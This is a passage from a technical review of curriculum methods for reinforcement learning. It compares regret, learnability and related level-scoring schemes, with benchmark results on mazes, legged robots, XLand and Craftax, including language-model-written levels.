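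The oracle depended on knowing which levels had a solution. With unrestricted random levels, a teacher that ranked by 1−p filled its buffer with impossible ones, and its students did poorly. JaxNav also gives the robot small rewards for getting closer to the goal, so a student can learn something from levels it always fails. That may have helped the oracle, which ranks those levels highest.

Another test weakens the case for regret as a general target. A teacher can avoid impossible levels without an oracle by considering only levels the student has solved at least once and scoring them by 1−p. This method did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A student there that doesn't yet know a task's rules may have to fail before it can succeed, so some of its regret may be impossible to remove.

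The shape of the learnability curve seems to matter less. In JaxNav, moving its peak from a 50% success rate to 60% gave the best results, though a peak at 99% did badly. A score that gave the same value to every level the agent solved sometimes but not always still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by a smaller margin than SFL did. So a large part of SFL's advantage comes from discarding levels that the agent always or never solves.

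### A teacher that learns its own probabilities

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, had access to the true regret in Minigrid, and they also changed how the teacher uses a score. Their teacher keeps a probability for every level in a buffer and adjusts these probabilities gradually. Student and teacher play the game

min_x max_y Σᵢ yᵢ s(x, i) + αH(y)

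where x stands for the student's parameters, yᵢ is the probability of level i, and s is the level's score. H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, and α sets its weight. As in the diffusion method of Chung and colleagues, the entropy term keeps the levels varied: the teacher's best reply gives each one a probability proportional to exp(s/α).

The entropy term also gives the teacher a single best reply that shifts smoothly as the student changes. Older guarantees for regret assumed that training had reached an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues prove that if the teacher learns much faster than the student, training will at some point produce a policy whose worst-case regret, with the entropy term included, can't be reduced by much through small changes. This policy may be only a local optimum, and training may not end with it. The proof also requires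 a fixed set of levels, a simple learning algorithm and a score that is directly opposed to the student's return. Regret meets that last condition, but learnability doesn't. The experiments used PPO and usually refreshed the buffer, and the proof covers neither.

A Minigrid experiment compared regret and learnability as scores for the same teacher, with ten runs for each. True regret gave by far the best results on the worst mazes, ahead of both the learnability version and SFL. Minigrid gives a reward only at the goal, so partial rewards can't explain this result.

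But true regret didn't help every teacher. PLR did no better with it than with MaxMC, which estimates regret, so bad estimates don't seem to be the whole problem. How a teacher spreads practice over its levels seems to matter too.

The largest reported gain came in XLand-Minigrid, where no one can compute the true regret. It appeared only when the teacher used learnability, not positive value loss.

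Craftax, the game similar to Minecraft, needed a new score because its returns aren't just success or failure. The researchers replaced p(1−p) with

σᵢ × N(μᵢ; μ, σ²)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the student's returns on level i, and μᵢ is their average. N is a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels in the buffer. The bell curve is necessary because, in several domains, returns varied a lot on levels where the student did very badly. With this score, both their teacher and an adapted SFL beat PLR, and the two performed about equally well.

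### TRACED: adding the student's surprise at the world

Most researchers have no oracle, so regret is useful to them only if they can estimate it better. TRACED, the method of Cho and colleagues, keeps ACCEL's editing of levels but changes the score. It trains an extra network to predict what the student will see next, and adds this network's average error to positive value loss:

estimated regret = positive value loss + α × prediction error

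Cho and colleagues argue that regret depends partly on future situations, which the student can't judge well if it doesn't know how the world will respond. They prove that the prediction error limits one part of the gap between the estimated and true regret. The other parts are grouped into a constant that may be large, and the best α depends on quantities nobody knows in practice. The added term may measure novelty more than regret, which would make it related to artificial curiosity.

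TRACED also raises the scores of levels that seem to help the student with other levels. After the student trains on a batch of levels, the teacher measures how far the estimated regret has fallen on the levels it replays next, and adds the average fall to the score of each level in the earlier batch. Cho and colleagues call this "co-learnability". It is a rough measure, because every level in a batch gets the same credit, regardless of how much it contributed to the fall.

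After 10,000 updates, TRACED's students solved 66% of attempts on 12 test mazes, against 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR, over ten runs. On six courses for the two-legged walker, the average return was 90 for TRACED and 50 for ACCEL, over five runs. By then, 15% of the walking courses in TRACED's buffer exceeded at least two of four difficulty thresholds, while none in ACCEL's buffer did. TRACED's maze runs took only 6% longer than ACCEL's.

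The advantage is mostly speed. Robust PLR reached 65% in the mazes after 20,000 updates. Cho and colleagues don't report TRACED's result at that point because in a longer run its success rate peaked early and then fluctuated, as ACCEL's did.

It is also unclear which part of TRACED contributes more to its performance. In one test, the solve rate fell from 70% to 40% without the prediction error and to 65% without co-learnability. Setting each term's weight to zero should have the same effect, but in another test this gave solve rates of 60% and 50%, respectively. The results for the same change differ too much to rank the two parts with confidence.

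The comparison with SFL used the four-robot version of JaxNav. TRACED was about as good as SFL on the worst levels and on average, and better than robust PLR. It didn't need separate scoring rounds to measure solve rates, which would make it an attractive alternative where simulation is slow. But the comparison used only three runs per method and about a fifth of the original training.

### DEGen: counting disappointments

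DEGen, a method by Mead and colleagues, builds a maze as the student moves through it. Their new regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), also works in replay methods, so researchers can test it separately from the generator.

Positive value loss counts outcomes that are better than the student expected, but Mead and colleagues point out that outcomes on hard levels are mostly worse than expected. MNA counts those instead. If the student expects a return of 0.9 at one point and 0.3 after a wrong turn, it has lost 0.6 in expected return, and MNA averages such losses over the episode.

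The student that expects 0.7 everywhere shows why MNA might work better. The student matches or exceeds its estimate when it succeeds and falls short by 0.7 when it fails, so the score is proportional to 0.7(1−p). This ranks the levels it has solved at least once in the same order as regret does. If its value estimates were accurate, the score would be proportional to p(1−p), as positive value loss is. Poor value estimates therefore push positive value loss toward easy levels and MNA toward hard ones.

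The table gives average solve rates on test levels over eight runs. In the second set of mazes, the student has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, and a box in a corner may be stuck permanently.

| Method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
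| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the mazes with a key, changing only PLR's score raised its performance from well below uniform sampling to well above SFL. Random mazes rarely require the key, so a level that the student solves half the time may not teach it to use one. Mead and colleagues suggest that SFL did poorly because it uses only the outcome of an episode, while MNA uses the whole route.

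Part of this reverses in Sokoban, where ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA, and PLR did equally well with either. Mead and colleagues' explanation is that a score that favors hard levels is less useful there, because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard.

So better estimates can make regret competitive again in practice, at least in mazes. They don't restore its theoretical guarantee, because MNA, like learnability, gives a score of zero to solvable levels that the student always fails. MNA's success is evidence for practising the harder of the levels the student sometimes solves, a more modest goal than minimising worst-case regret.

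### Where learnability runs out

In its original form, p(1−p) applies only to tasks that end in clear success or failure, in worlds without randomness. If a coin toss decides the outcome of a level, the score stays high however long the agent trains, as does PLR's original score. The generalised score for Craftax doesn't require clear success or failure, but it still measures variation in returns, so luck would inflate it in the same way.

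The extra attempts are practical only when running the environment takes little time compared with training. This is usually true of grid worlds on a graphics processor, but not of slower simulators or real robots. Even in XLand-Minigrid, a fast simulator, Monette and colleagues found that SFL took more than nine hours per run, compared with under three for PLR and three and a half for their own teacher, which uses learnability.

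SFL also can't choose a level that the generator never produces. If one random level in 100,000 were useful, only about one in twenty batches of 5,000 would contain one. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that random generation may fail in very large spaces, where it might rarely produce even a valid level.

Mead and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen in quite small ones. In Sokoban, one unreachable box makes a level impossible, and SFL's students solved almost nothing. SFL keeps 1,000 levels per round there, so if the student solved fewer than 1,000 of the levels it tried, the rest of the buffer would have scored zero. PLR also used random levels, but it can keep a useful level as long as its score stays high, while SFL has to find new ones every round.

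A better score doesn't remove the problem. In mazes with a key, PLR with MNA reached 77% on a 17-by-17 grid and DEGen reached 78%. On a 21-by-21 grid, PLR fell to 43% while DEGen reached 80%.

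## How much do these curricula gain over uniform sampling in controlled tests?

In controlled tests, the gain from curricula over uniform sampling has ranged from zero to about 40 percentage points. The largest gain came on a simulated four-legged robot, and random sampling from easier terrain produced nearly all of it. This range is hard to interpret without knowing what each comparison controlled for.

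### What has to be equal

Methods differ in how much simulation they need for each update of the student. Robust PLR, which trains only on replayed levels, usually plays about two episodes for every one it trains on. Suppose uniform sampling solves 60% of test levels after 10,000 updates and 70% after 20,000, and robust PLR solves 66% after 10,000. Robust PLR leads by 6 points at equal updates, but uniform sampling can make 20,000 updates with the same amount of simulation, which puts it ahead by 4. Comparing at equal updates makes sense when simulation takes very little time, and comparing at equal steps makes sense when the simulator is slow. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods mainly at equal updates, while Gilewicz and colleagues compare them at equal steps. A comparison that doesn't count the steps taken by PAIRED's second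 student gives PAIRED twice as much simulation as the other methods.

Unequal tuning can make one method appear better than another when the two are equally good. Suppose two methods both have a true solve rate of 60% at every setting, and researchers measure each setting with a standard error of 3 points. The best of 4 settings will appear to reach 63% on average, and the best of 60 will appear to reach 67%. Replay methods have more settings to tune than uniform sampling, so their scores will be inflated more unless researchers retrain with the chosen settings and new random seeds and report those results.

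Runs that differ only in random seed can also end with very different scores. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, the difference between two methods' mean scores has to exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level with five runs each, or about 5 points with ten runs each.

The choice of test set can reverse a ranking. In Gilewicz and colleagues' simulations of the Barkour robot, PLR with learnability as its score trailed random easy-level training by 28 points on mild levels but led it by 17 on held-out terrain. On a test set that mixed the two, easy-level training would win whenever mild levels made up more than 37% of the set.

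A test can also be too easy to separate the methods. Liu and Chen trained students in mazes with up to 60 wall blocks. On 1,000 random test mazes, uniform sampling solved 95.0%, PLR 97.7% and ACCEL 97.6%. The curricula gained less than 3 points, although they removed about half of the failures. On ten difficult mazes designed by hand, PLR and ACCEL solved only about 80%. The researchers' own method, PATH, beat ACCEL by 2 points on the random mazes and by about 18 on the hand-designed ones. The choice of average also mattered. ACCEL's interquartile mean on the hand-designed mazes was nearly perfect because it excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results, and most of the failures were in the bottom quarter.

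### The same mazes, with gains of 9 and 27 points

Careful comparisons used to be slow because one maze run with the standard code took 63 hours for uniform sampling and 426 hours for PAIRED. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) cut these times to 3 and 7 hours by rewriting the methods and the maze simulator to run entirely on a graphics processor. The researchers could then search for good settings for every method, including uniform sampling, with five runs per setting.

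They tested the students on a standard set of unfamiliar mazes after 30,000 updates, with ten runs per method. They also repeated the experiment with a newer type of memory network in the student. These are the average solve rates:

| Version | Uniform sampling | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62% | 52% | 71% | 75% |
| minimax, original type of network | 55% | 63% | 82% | 83% |
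| minimax, newer type of network | 58% | 58% | 68% | 74% |

Robust PLR's gain over uniform sampling was 9 points in the original code, 27 in the rewrite and 10 with the newer network. PAIRED did worse than uniform sampling in the original code, better in the rewrite and equally well with the newer network. How much a curriculum gains therefore also depends on the student's network and the learning algorithm's settings.

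These comparisons are at equal updates, which favours replay. With the settings Jiang and colleagues used, 30,000 updates should take about 246 million steps with uniform sampling, 492 million with robust PLR and 553 million with ACCEL. But they also built a version of PLR that scores new levels and replays old ones at the same time, on the same processor. It took 3 hours, the same as uniform sampling, and solved 80% of the test mazes, 25 percentage points more than uniform sampling did.

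Even with a single method, the same number of updates can involve different amounts of experience. When the researchers raised the number of mazes running in parallel from 32 to 2,048, students solved many more test mazes after the same number of updates. With larger batches, students generally needed fewer updates but more simulated steps to reach a given standard. A researcher who counts only updates could therefore mistake the effect of a larger batch for that of a better curriculum.

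Other researchers got better results from uniform sampling. In 2024 Coward, Beukman and Foerster released JaxUED, which rewrote minimax's methods as short, self-contained programs. According to Gilewicz and colleagues, both the JaxUED study and *No Regrets* found uniform sampling to be a strong baseline in two-dimensional environments. The level generator may explain part of the disagreement, since replay's advantage nearly disappeared in earlier maze experiments when random mazes contained more walls.

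### Moving a curriculum to another game

Researchers usually first test a new curriculum in an environment that suits it. Sullivan and colleagues built Syllabus, a library that adds a curriculum to existing training code, to test how well the main methods transfer to other environments. They first reproduced the published results of PLR on Procgen and of learning progress on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, so a programming error is unlikely to explain their later results. They then tuned each curriculum separately in four environments.

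On ten of the Procgen games, only PLR beat uniform sampling overall. Learning progress and SFL beat uniform sampling in some games but never beat PLR. In Dodgeball, uniform sampling was the only method whose students scored anything.

The results in Crafter were the opposite. The task list contained 105 possible tasks and 1,024 impossible ones, so about 91% of uniform practice went to impossible tasks. Students trained this way did barely better than acting at random. PLR improved slowly, learning progress did well, and SFL did significantly better than learning progress. Crafter is an easy test for a curriculum, because most of the benefit comes from discarding impossible tasks that the researchers added. Sullivan and colleagues also point out that each skill in the game leads directly to the next, since a student that can make one tool has what it needs to start on another.

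No curriculum produced a lasting gain in the other two games. In NetHack, a dungeon game that may take a skilled player more than 50,000 moves to win, PLR did about as well as uniform sampling. Learning progress and SFL sped up learning at first but ended with lower scores. In Neural MMO, where 128 agents share a world, the curricula chose the map, and none did well against uniform sampling.

The probable reason is that the teacher controlled something that hardly affected difficulty. In NetHack it chose the random seed of each game, but two games with the same seed can diverge within a few moves. A high score therefore describes only one playthrough, and replaying the seed doesn't recreate it. In Neural MMO the other agents probably matter more than the map. Sullivan and colleagues suggest having the teacher choose something more meaningful, such as the opponents or the reward. A hand-made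 curriculum of increasingly difficult rewards improved several measures in Neural MMO.

Outside Crafter, learning progress and SFL may also have done poorly because of how competence was measured. Both methods need a solve rate, which these games don't have, so the researchers used the student's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They suspect that this score is a worse guide to competence than PLR's value errors. If so, the results are evidence against using these methods in games without a solve rate, but not against the ideas of learning progress and learnability.

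### Fourteen curricula on five robots

The broadest controlled test so far is the benchmark that Gilewicz and colleagues released in October 2026. They trained students with fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, running each combination five times, for a total of 350 runs. The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which a Polish university built. The student, a PPO controller that moves the legs without seeing the ground, had the same settings under every curriculum.

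A random level at full difficulty may combine slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. The researchers make it easier by moving it toward flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

Here θ is the list of eight terrain parameters, and d is the difficulty. At d = 0.25, stairs 4 centimetres high become 1 centimetre high. A robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends the episode far enough from its starting point, with the distance scaled to its size. The tests used random levels at difficulties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and held-out terrain with regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, each at four strengths.

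The adaptive terrain curriculum came from robotics. Rudin and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Gilewicz and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard for training legged robots. In the original version, each robot moves up or down a grid of terrain difficulties depending on how far it walks. The benchmark's version works like this:

1. The teacher draws 256 random levels and keeps them for the whole run.
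2. Each level starts at a difficulty between 0 and 0.5, in steps of 0.1, and 32 copies of the robot attempt it.
3. If at least half of them succeed, the difficulty rises by 0.1.
4. Otherwise, it falls by 0.1 if the robots on average cover less than half the distance their commands called for.
5. A level that the robots pass at full difficulty restarts at a random difficulty.

This keeps practice near the edge of the agent's ability without a score function or a buffer, but someone must know in advance how to make a level easier.

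The table gives success rates on Go1. "Mild" means random levels at a difficulty of 0.25.

| Method | Mild levels | Held-out terrain | Full difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 17.5% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 19.1% |
| Uniform sampling, easy levels | 61.6% | 38.6% | 13.2% |
| Uniform sampling, random difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 15.8% |
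| ACCEL, scored by learnability | 57.0% | 41.4% | 15.4% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 16.0% |
| ACCEL, edits that also raise difficulty | 49.4% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 8.3% |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 10.3% |
| Uniform sampling, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 3.9% |
| PAIRED, with ACCEL's buffer and edits | 33.3% | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| PAIRED, one-way copying | 29.5% | 37.2% | 4.1% |
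| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 4.1% |
| PAIRED, two-way copying | 24.6% | 21.1% | 4.4% |

On mild levels, the best curriculum beat full-difficulty uniform sampling by 29 points. But the top seven methods all had access to easier levels than uniform sampling normally provides, and two of them didn't adapt to the student. On held-out terrain, every method except PAIRED with two-way copying beat full-difficulty uniform sampling, by 7 to 16 points. PAIRED itself was 6 points behind on the mild levels and 7 points ahead on held-out terrain.

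The benchmark's "SFL" row reports results for robust PLR with learnability as the score. This version keeps PLR's buffer and changes only the score, so its results are evidence about learnability as a score for PLR, not about the SFL method in *No Regrets*.

On the Go1 robot, ACCEL trained on only 786 million of its billion steps because scoring used the rest, while uniform sampling trained on all of them. PAIRED's second student didn't count toward the step budget. PAIRED took almost twice as long as the other methods and still did worse than robust PLR on every robot except Spot.

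To compare methods across robots, the researchers defined the top group for each test as the method with the best average plus every method not significantly below it. Five robots, each tested on four sets of random or held-out levels, gave 20 top groups. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11, and uniform sampling with random difficulty in 7. Robust PLR and uniform sampling at full difficulty were in none.

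These counts are rough. Each top group comes from comparing the best method with the 13 others, so the 20 groups involve 260 comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for that number. Even if all 14 methods were equally good, about 13 or more comparisons would appear significant at the 5% level. With only five runs per method, a method can also get into a top group because its results vary widely. On W01-TEK's mild levels, PAIRED with two-way copying averaged 70.3% and was in the top group because its runs varied so much that its deficit wasn't significant, while uniform sampling of easy levels averaged 90.2% with little variation and was left out.

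### Adaptation or easier levels?

The mild test favours students trained on easy levels, but the full-difficulty test favours the uniform-sampling student, which trained on exactly the same distribution of levels. Even so, that student wasn't in the top group on any robot. On Go1 it solved 3.9% of the full-difficulty levels, while a student trained only on easy levels solved 13.2%. The benefit of easy levels therefore can't come entirely from their similarity to the test levels.

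Full-difficulty training did teach Go1 to walk on flat ground. The student succeeded there 65.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% when training included easy levels, and the robot's random commands cap success at roughly 70%. But the student lacked skill on uneven ground. Perhaps its levels combined so many obstacles that it seldom got far enough to learn to deal with any of them.

Easier levels helped much less on W01-TEK, where agents trained at full difficulty solved 36.0% of the hardest levels and agents trained on easy levels solved 37.8%. The researchers had chosen the terrain parameter ranges on this robot so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible. On the other robots, the same ranges produced levels that even the best method rarely solved. Part of the large gain on Go1 therefore comes from a generator poorly suited to Go1.

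The best control for adaptation is again uniform sampling with a random difficulty for each level. These are the success rates on held-out terrain:

| Robot | Uniform, full difficulty | Uniform, random difficulty | Terrain curriculum | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| Go1 | 30.2% | 42.5% | 45.8% | 45.1% |
| Go2 | 20.4% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | 22.3% | 34.2% | 42.8% | 38.3% |
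| Spot | 9.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 17.1% |

As on Go1, random difficulty alone accounts for more than half of the terrain curriculum's gain on the other robots, and for over 90% of it on W01-TEK, Go2 and Spot. Adapting the difficulty adds the most on Barkour, about 9 points. The evidence for adaptation is stronger with ACCEL, which beat random difficulty by 3 to 6 points on four of the five robots despite training for about 20% fewer steps.

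Even these differences may not be due to adaptation. Random difficulty spreads practice evenly from flat ground to full difficulty, and ACCEL may have outperformed it only by spending more time on moderately difficult terrain. In that case, a fixed mix with the same proportions would have worked just as well. Training a new student on ACCEL's recorded levels in random order would help test this, but the benchmark has no such control.

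Robust PLR is a more direct test of selection because it draws new levels at full difficulty, as uniform sampling does. On mild levels, it gained 11 points over uniform sampling on Go1 and 13 on Barkour, and both differences were statistically clear. It had no clear advantage on the other three robots. Its gains may have come partly from finding the easier levels among those drawn at random, because it gives low scores to levels on which the student always does as badly as predicted.

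A simple form of adaptation also did well in Liu and Chen's mazes. PATH starts with an empty room and adds one to five blocks each time the student masters the current maze. If the student stays stuck for too long, PATH abandons that sequence and starts another. The maze experiment ended before PATH's second phase, which favours mazes with high positive value loss, so PATH reached its 98% solve rate on the hand-designed mazes without using a score function. ACCEL also builds up its mazes from empty rooms, but it makes them harder without waiting for mastery, so the waiting may explain PATH's lead.

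Scores did help on the two-legged walker, where PATH switched to the second phase after 8,000 updates and students that continued without that phase stopped improving. On 1,000 random courses, most of which were too hard for any of the students, PATH solved an average of 11% over only five runs, compared with 4% for ACCEL, 2% for PLR and 1% for uniform sampling. Like the terrain curriculum, PATH requires someone to specify in advance what makes a level harder.

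### How far the robot results carry over

On mild levels, the fourteen methods ranked similarly on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.86. On Spot's mild levels, where all fourteen were within 4 points of each other, the ranking was either unrelated to those on the other robots or roughly the reverse. On Spot's held-out terrain, PAIRED with two-way copying did best, solving 23.2%, compared with 9.9% for full-difficulty uniform sampling. On Go2, that version of PAIRED hardly learned to walk and solved only 0.2% of mild levels. For someone who has a new robot and can't run trials, Gilewicz and colleagues suggest the terrain curriculum, which was most often in a top group, followed by ACCEL.

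The benchmark also stopped some of its students while they were still improving. The table compares full-difficulty uniform sampling with the best method on mild levels:

| Robot | Uniform sampling | Best method | Gain, in points | Progress at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 91.2% | 6.7 | Levelled off |
| Go1 | 34.9% | 64.0% | 29.1 | Still rising |
| Go2 | 20.0% | 34.1% | 14.1 | Levelled off |
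| Barkour | 20.9% | 60.1% | 39.2 | Still rising |
| Spot | 14.9% | 17.9% | 3.0 | Levelled off |

The gains are largest on Go1 and Barkour, the two robots on which training hadn't finished. The results there show which methods learn most in a billion steps, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap would remain if uniform sampling were trained for longer.

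## What have they achieved in very large task spaces?

Curricula have beaten uniform sampling by wide margins when random tasks were rarely solvable, or when the teacher could change the rules and the student's starting position as well as the layout.

These spaces are large because the parts of a task can be combined in many ways. A task in XLand consists of a world, a game and any other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which introduced XLand, estimates that a world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10^16 layouts. About 200 basic conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere, combine into more than 10^37 two-player games. That gives over 10^53 pairs of layout and game. Other players add further variety, since the student may do best to go for the yellow sphere if another player runs off with the purple one, but may have to hide first if that player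 hunts it instead.

Combination also produces many useless tasks. If the goal is for a purple sphere to be either in sight or out of sight, the agent always receives reward, so every policy is equally good. Other goals require objects that the world doesn't contain. Training also covers only a tiny fraction of the space. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA for 100 billion steps in XLand 2.0. Each trial lasted at least 75 steps and each chosen task was used for 30 trials, so AdA can have trained on at most about 44 million tasks. That is 0.2% of the 25 billion tasks in its pool, which was a tiny sample of the 10^40 possible tasks.

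### When most combinations are impossible

Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) built a small test of this problem in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*. Their levels are grid worlds with one to six rooms, and their tasks are instructions of one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". They drew tasks and levels separately, so an instruction to open a red door could come with a level that had no doors. The student got a reward only for completing the whole instruction.

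Suppose each step of a task is possible in a fifth of levels, independently of the other steps. A one-step task is then possible in 20% of levels, and a five-step task in 0.03%. If tasks of one to five steps are equally common, about 5% of random pairings of a task and a level are solvable, and 80% of those have only one step. Random practice would therefore contain hardly any solvable long tasks.

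Furelos-Blanco and colleagues applied robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of tasks and levels, storing each pair together in the buffer. ACCEL could add or remove rooms, objects and steps of the instruction. If the student completed only part of an instruction, ACCEL could also turn that part into an easier task, or make a new task from the remaining steps, starting from the point the student had reached.

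Over five runs per method, students trained by uniform sampling solved almost none of the test problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better and had similar averages, but ACCEL did better on the hardest problems. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and one step also did well, although all its harder problems came from edits.

This test favours curricula because the researchers chose a generator that rarely produces solvable pairs. They also describe a better generator, which draws the level first and then names only objects in it. This raises the share of solvable pairs without measuring the student, and they acknowledge that uniform sampling can work when most pairs are solvable.

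### Filtering tasks in XLand

The 2021 XLand agent used a filter that tested each candidate task before training on it, partly by comparing the agent with a no-op policy, which does nothing. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* extended this filter for its agent, AdA, and compared it with PLR and uniform sampling.

AdA's tasks include rules that make some objects vanish and others appear. In one test task, the student has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The student gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them, so it can experiment in one trial and use what it found in the next.

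No-op filtering worked like this:

1. The teacher draws a random task from the pool.
2. The student and the no-op policy each attempt it ten times, without any training. The score is the reward collected, as a fraction of the trial's length.
3. The teacher rejects the task as too easy if the student scores 0.4 or more in over five attempts.
4. It also rejects the task unless the student's results differ from those of doing nothing. At least one attempt must beat the no-op policy's best score by 0.01, or at least three must fall short of its worst by 0.01.
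5. The student's own best and worst scores must differ by at least 0.01.
6. If the task passes, the student trains on it for 30 episodes.

The team also set a limit on the no-op policy's score, meant to exclude tasks that an agent can solve by doing nothing. But the limit was 1.1 times the length of the trial, so if the reward per step is at most 1, it can't have excluded any tasks.

The filter has no score function, but it still favours certain solve rates. Suppose every attempt either fails completely or clearly succeeds, and doing nothing always scores zero. A task then passes if the student succeeds in one to five of its ten attempts:

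| Student's solve rate | Chance that the task passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

The filter is most likely to accept a task when the student's solve rate is just under 30%, whereas learnability peaks at 50%. The filter therefore tends to accept harder tasks, often ones that the student has only begun to solve.

### PLR with several trials per task

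The team adapted robust PLR, with a buffer of 1,000 tasks. In 80% of draws, the student attempted a new task without training on it. In the other 20%, it trained on a stored task for 30 trials. A task's score was the average size of the temporal-difference errors in the last trial.

The team used only the last trial because the student is still experimenting in the earlier ones, and its predictions then are often wrong even on tasks it later does well. Errors in the last trial are more likely to show a real weakness. These errors also tend to be larger when the student has had fewer trials, so the teacher compares each score with the running average for tasks with the same number of trials.

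Both methods strongly outperformed uniform sampling, whether the student had one trial or many. PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially when the student had more trials. Both methods also beat uniform sampling when the team compared them by total computation, which matters because no-op filtering uses so much computation to test tasks. Both moved practice from simple tasks to complex ones, although neither measures complexity.

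The team plotted these gains but didn't state their size, and it trained only one agent per method. To justify using single runs, it trained one version of AdA five times and found that the median test score, on a scale from about 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of at most 0.04. If other versions vary as little, a gap between two single runs would have to exceed about 0.11 to be significant at the 5% level. The team reports that the gaps in its comparisons were much larger than one standard deviation, but it didn't measure how much scores vary among agents trained by uniform sampling.

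Agents that used no-op filtering also got higher test scores with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network. When every task took place in an empty room, larger networks performed worse beyond a certain size, but in varied worlds, increasing the size kept helping well past that point.

The full-size AdA trained with PLR for about four weeks, at first imitating a smaller agent that had taken a week to train. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players did. One task that people could solve but AdA couldn't required using a third object to push two others together, because touching either of those two destroyed it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so selecting from random tasks would seldom have given AdA practice at them.

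### Craftax, where skills depend on one another

In XLand the difficulty is finding good tasks among an enormous number of poor ones, whereas Craftax has a single main task that is too long for the student to learn at once. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights through a surface world and eight floors below it. The game has 67 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a maximum of 226. Many depend on others, as in the Minecraft study. The player normally has to kill eight monsters on a floor before the way down opens.

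The usual curricula can choose only the world's random seed, which determines where the trees, ore and lava are. The recipes, the monsters and the long route down are the same for every seed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* found that the strongest existing method was plain uniform sampling, with a new random world for every episode, which reached an average return of 41.59 after 2 billion steps. PLR, SFL and a version of uniform sampling that reused worlds for a while did no better. The problem resembles the one in NetHack, where choosing seeds hardly affected what the student had to learn.

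### Levels written by a language model

The study's own method, DiCode, has a language model write new levels as short programs. A program can change the terrain, the monsters, the student's equipment and some of the rules, and it sets one or more achievements as the goal. For instance, one level might start the student beside a furnace with most of what it needs to make iron armour, and the next might leave out the furnace.

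The archive starts with four levels written by hand. After that, each round goes as follows:

1. The teacher picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time, and whose existing offspring it all solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, the chance of selection is proportional to p(1−p).
2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, both on that level and on each achievement in the ordinary game. It describes a new level in words and then writes the code.
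3. The student plays each new level briefly to check that the program runs. About 60% of the programs do, and the teacher discards the others.
4. The student trains on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the steps. The teacher picks old levels by PLR's rule, with learnability as the score.

Reaching a level's goal earns a bonus of at least twice the student's recent return in the ordinary game. Without this bonus, the student could collect easy points for eating and gathering wood instead of pursuing the goal. Its success rate would then be low, and the teacher would wrongly treat the level as too hard.

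DiCode's students reached an average return of 48.55 over eight runs with a language model of 235 billion parameters, 17% above uniform sampling. All tests used the ordinary game, in 1,024 worlds kept out of training. The gains were largest on skills that come late in the chain. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best other method, and reached the gnomish mines, two floors down, in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which no other method's students managed.

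For the same number of training steps, a DiCode run took 32 hours and uniform sampling took 9 on the same type of processor. DiCode also needed four more processors for its language model. Compiling new levels took nearly half of the 32 hours. Uniform sampling could have trained for about three and a half times as many steps in that time.

### What the language model contributed

The researchers removed or weakened one part of DiCode at a time, with five runs for each version:

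| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method, 235B model | 48.55 |
| Parent levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| 80B model | 45.88 |
| 30B model | 44.38 |
| Model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Model sees no parent level or results | 41.12 |

Picking parents at random instead of by learnability kept about 70% of the gain over uniform sampling, but it hurt the late skills. Success against gnome warriors fell from 15% to under 1%, although the average return fell by only 2 points.

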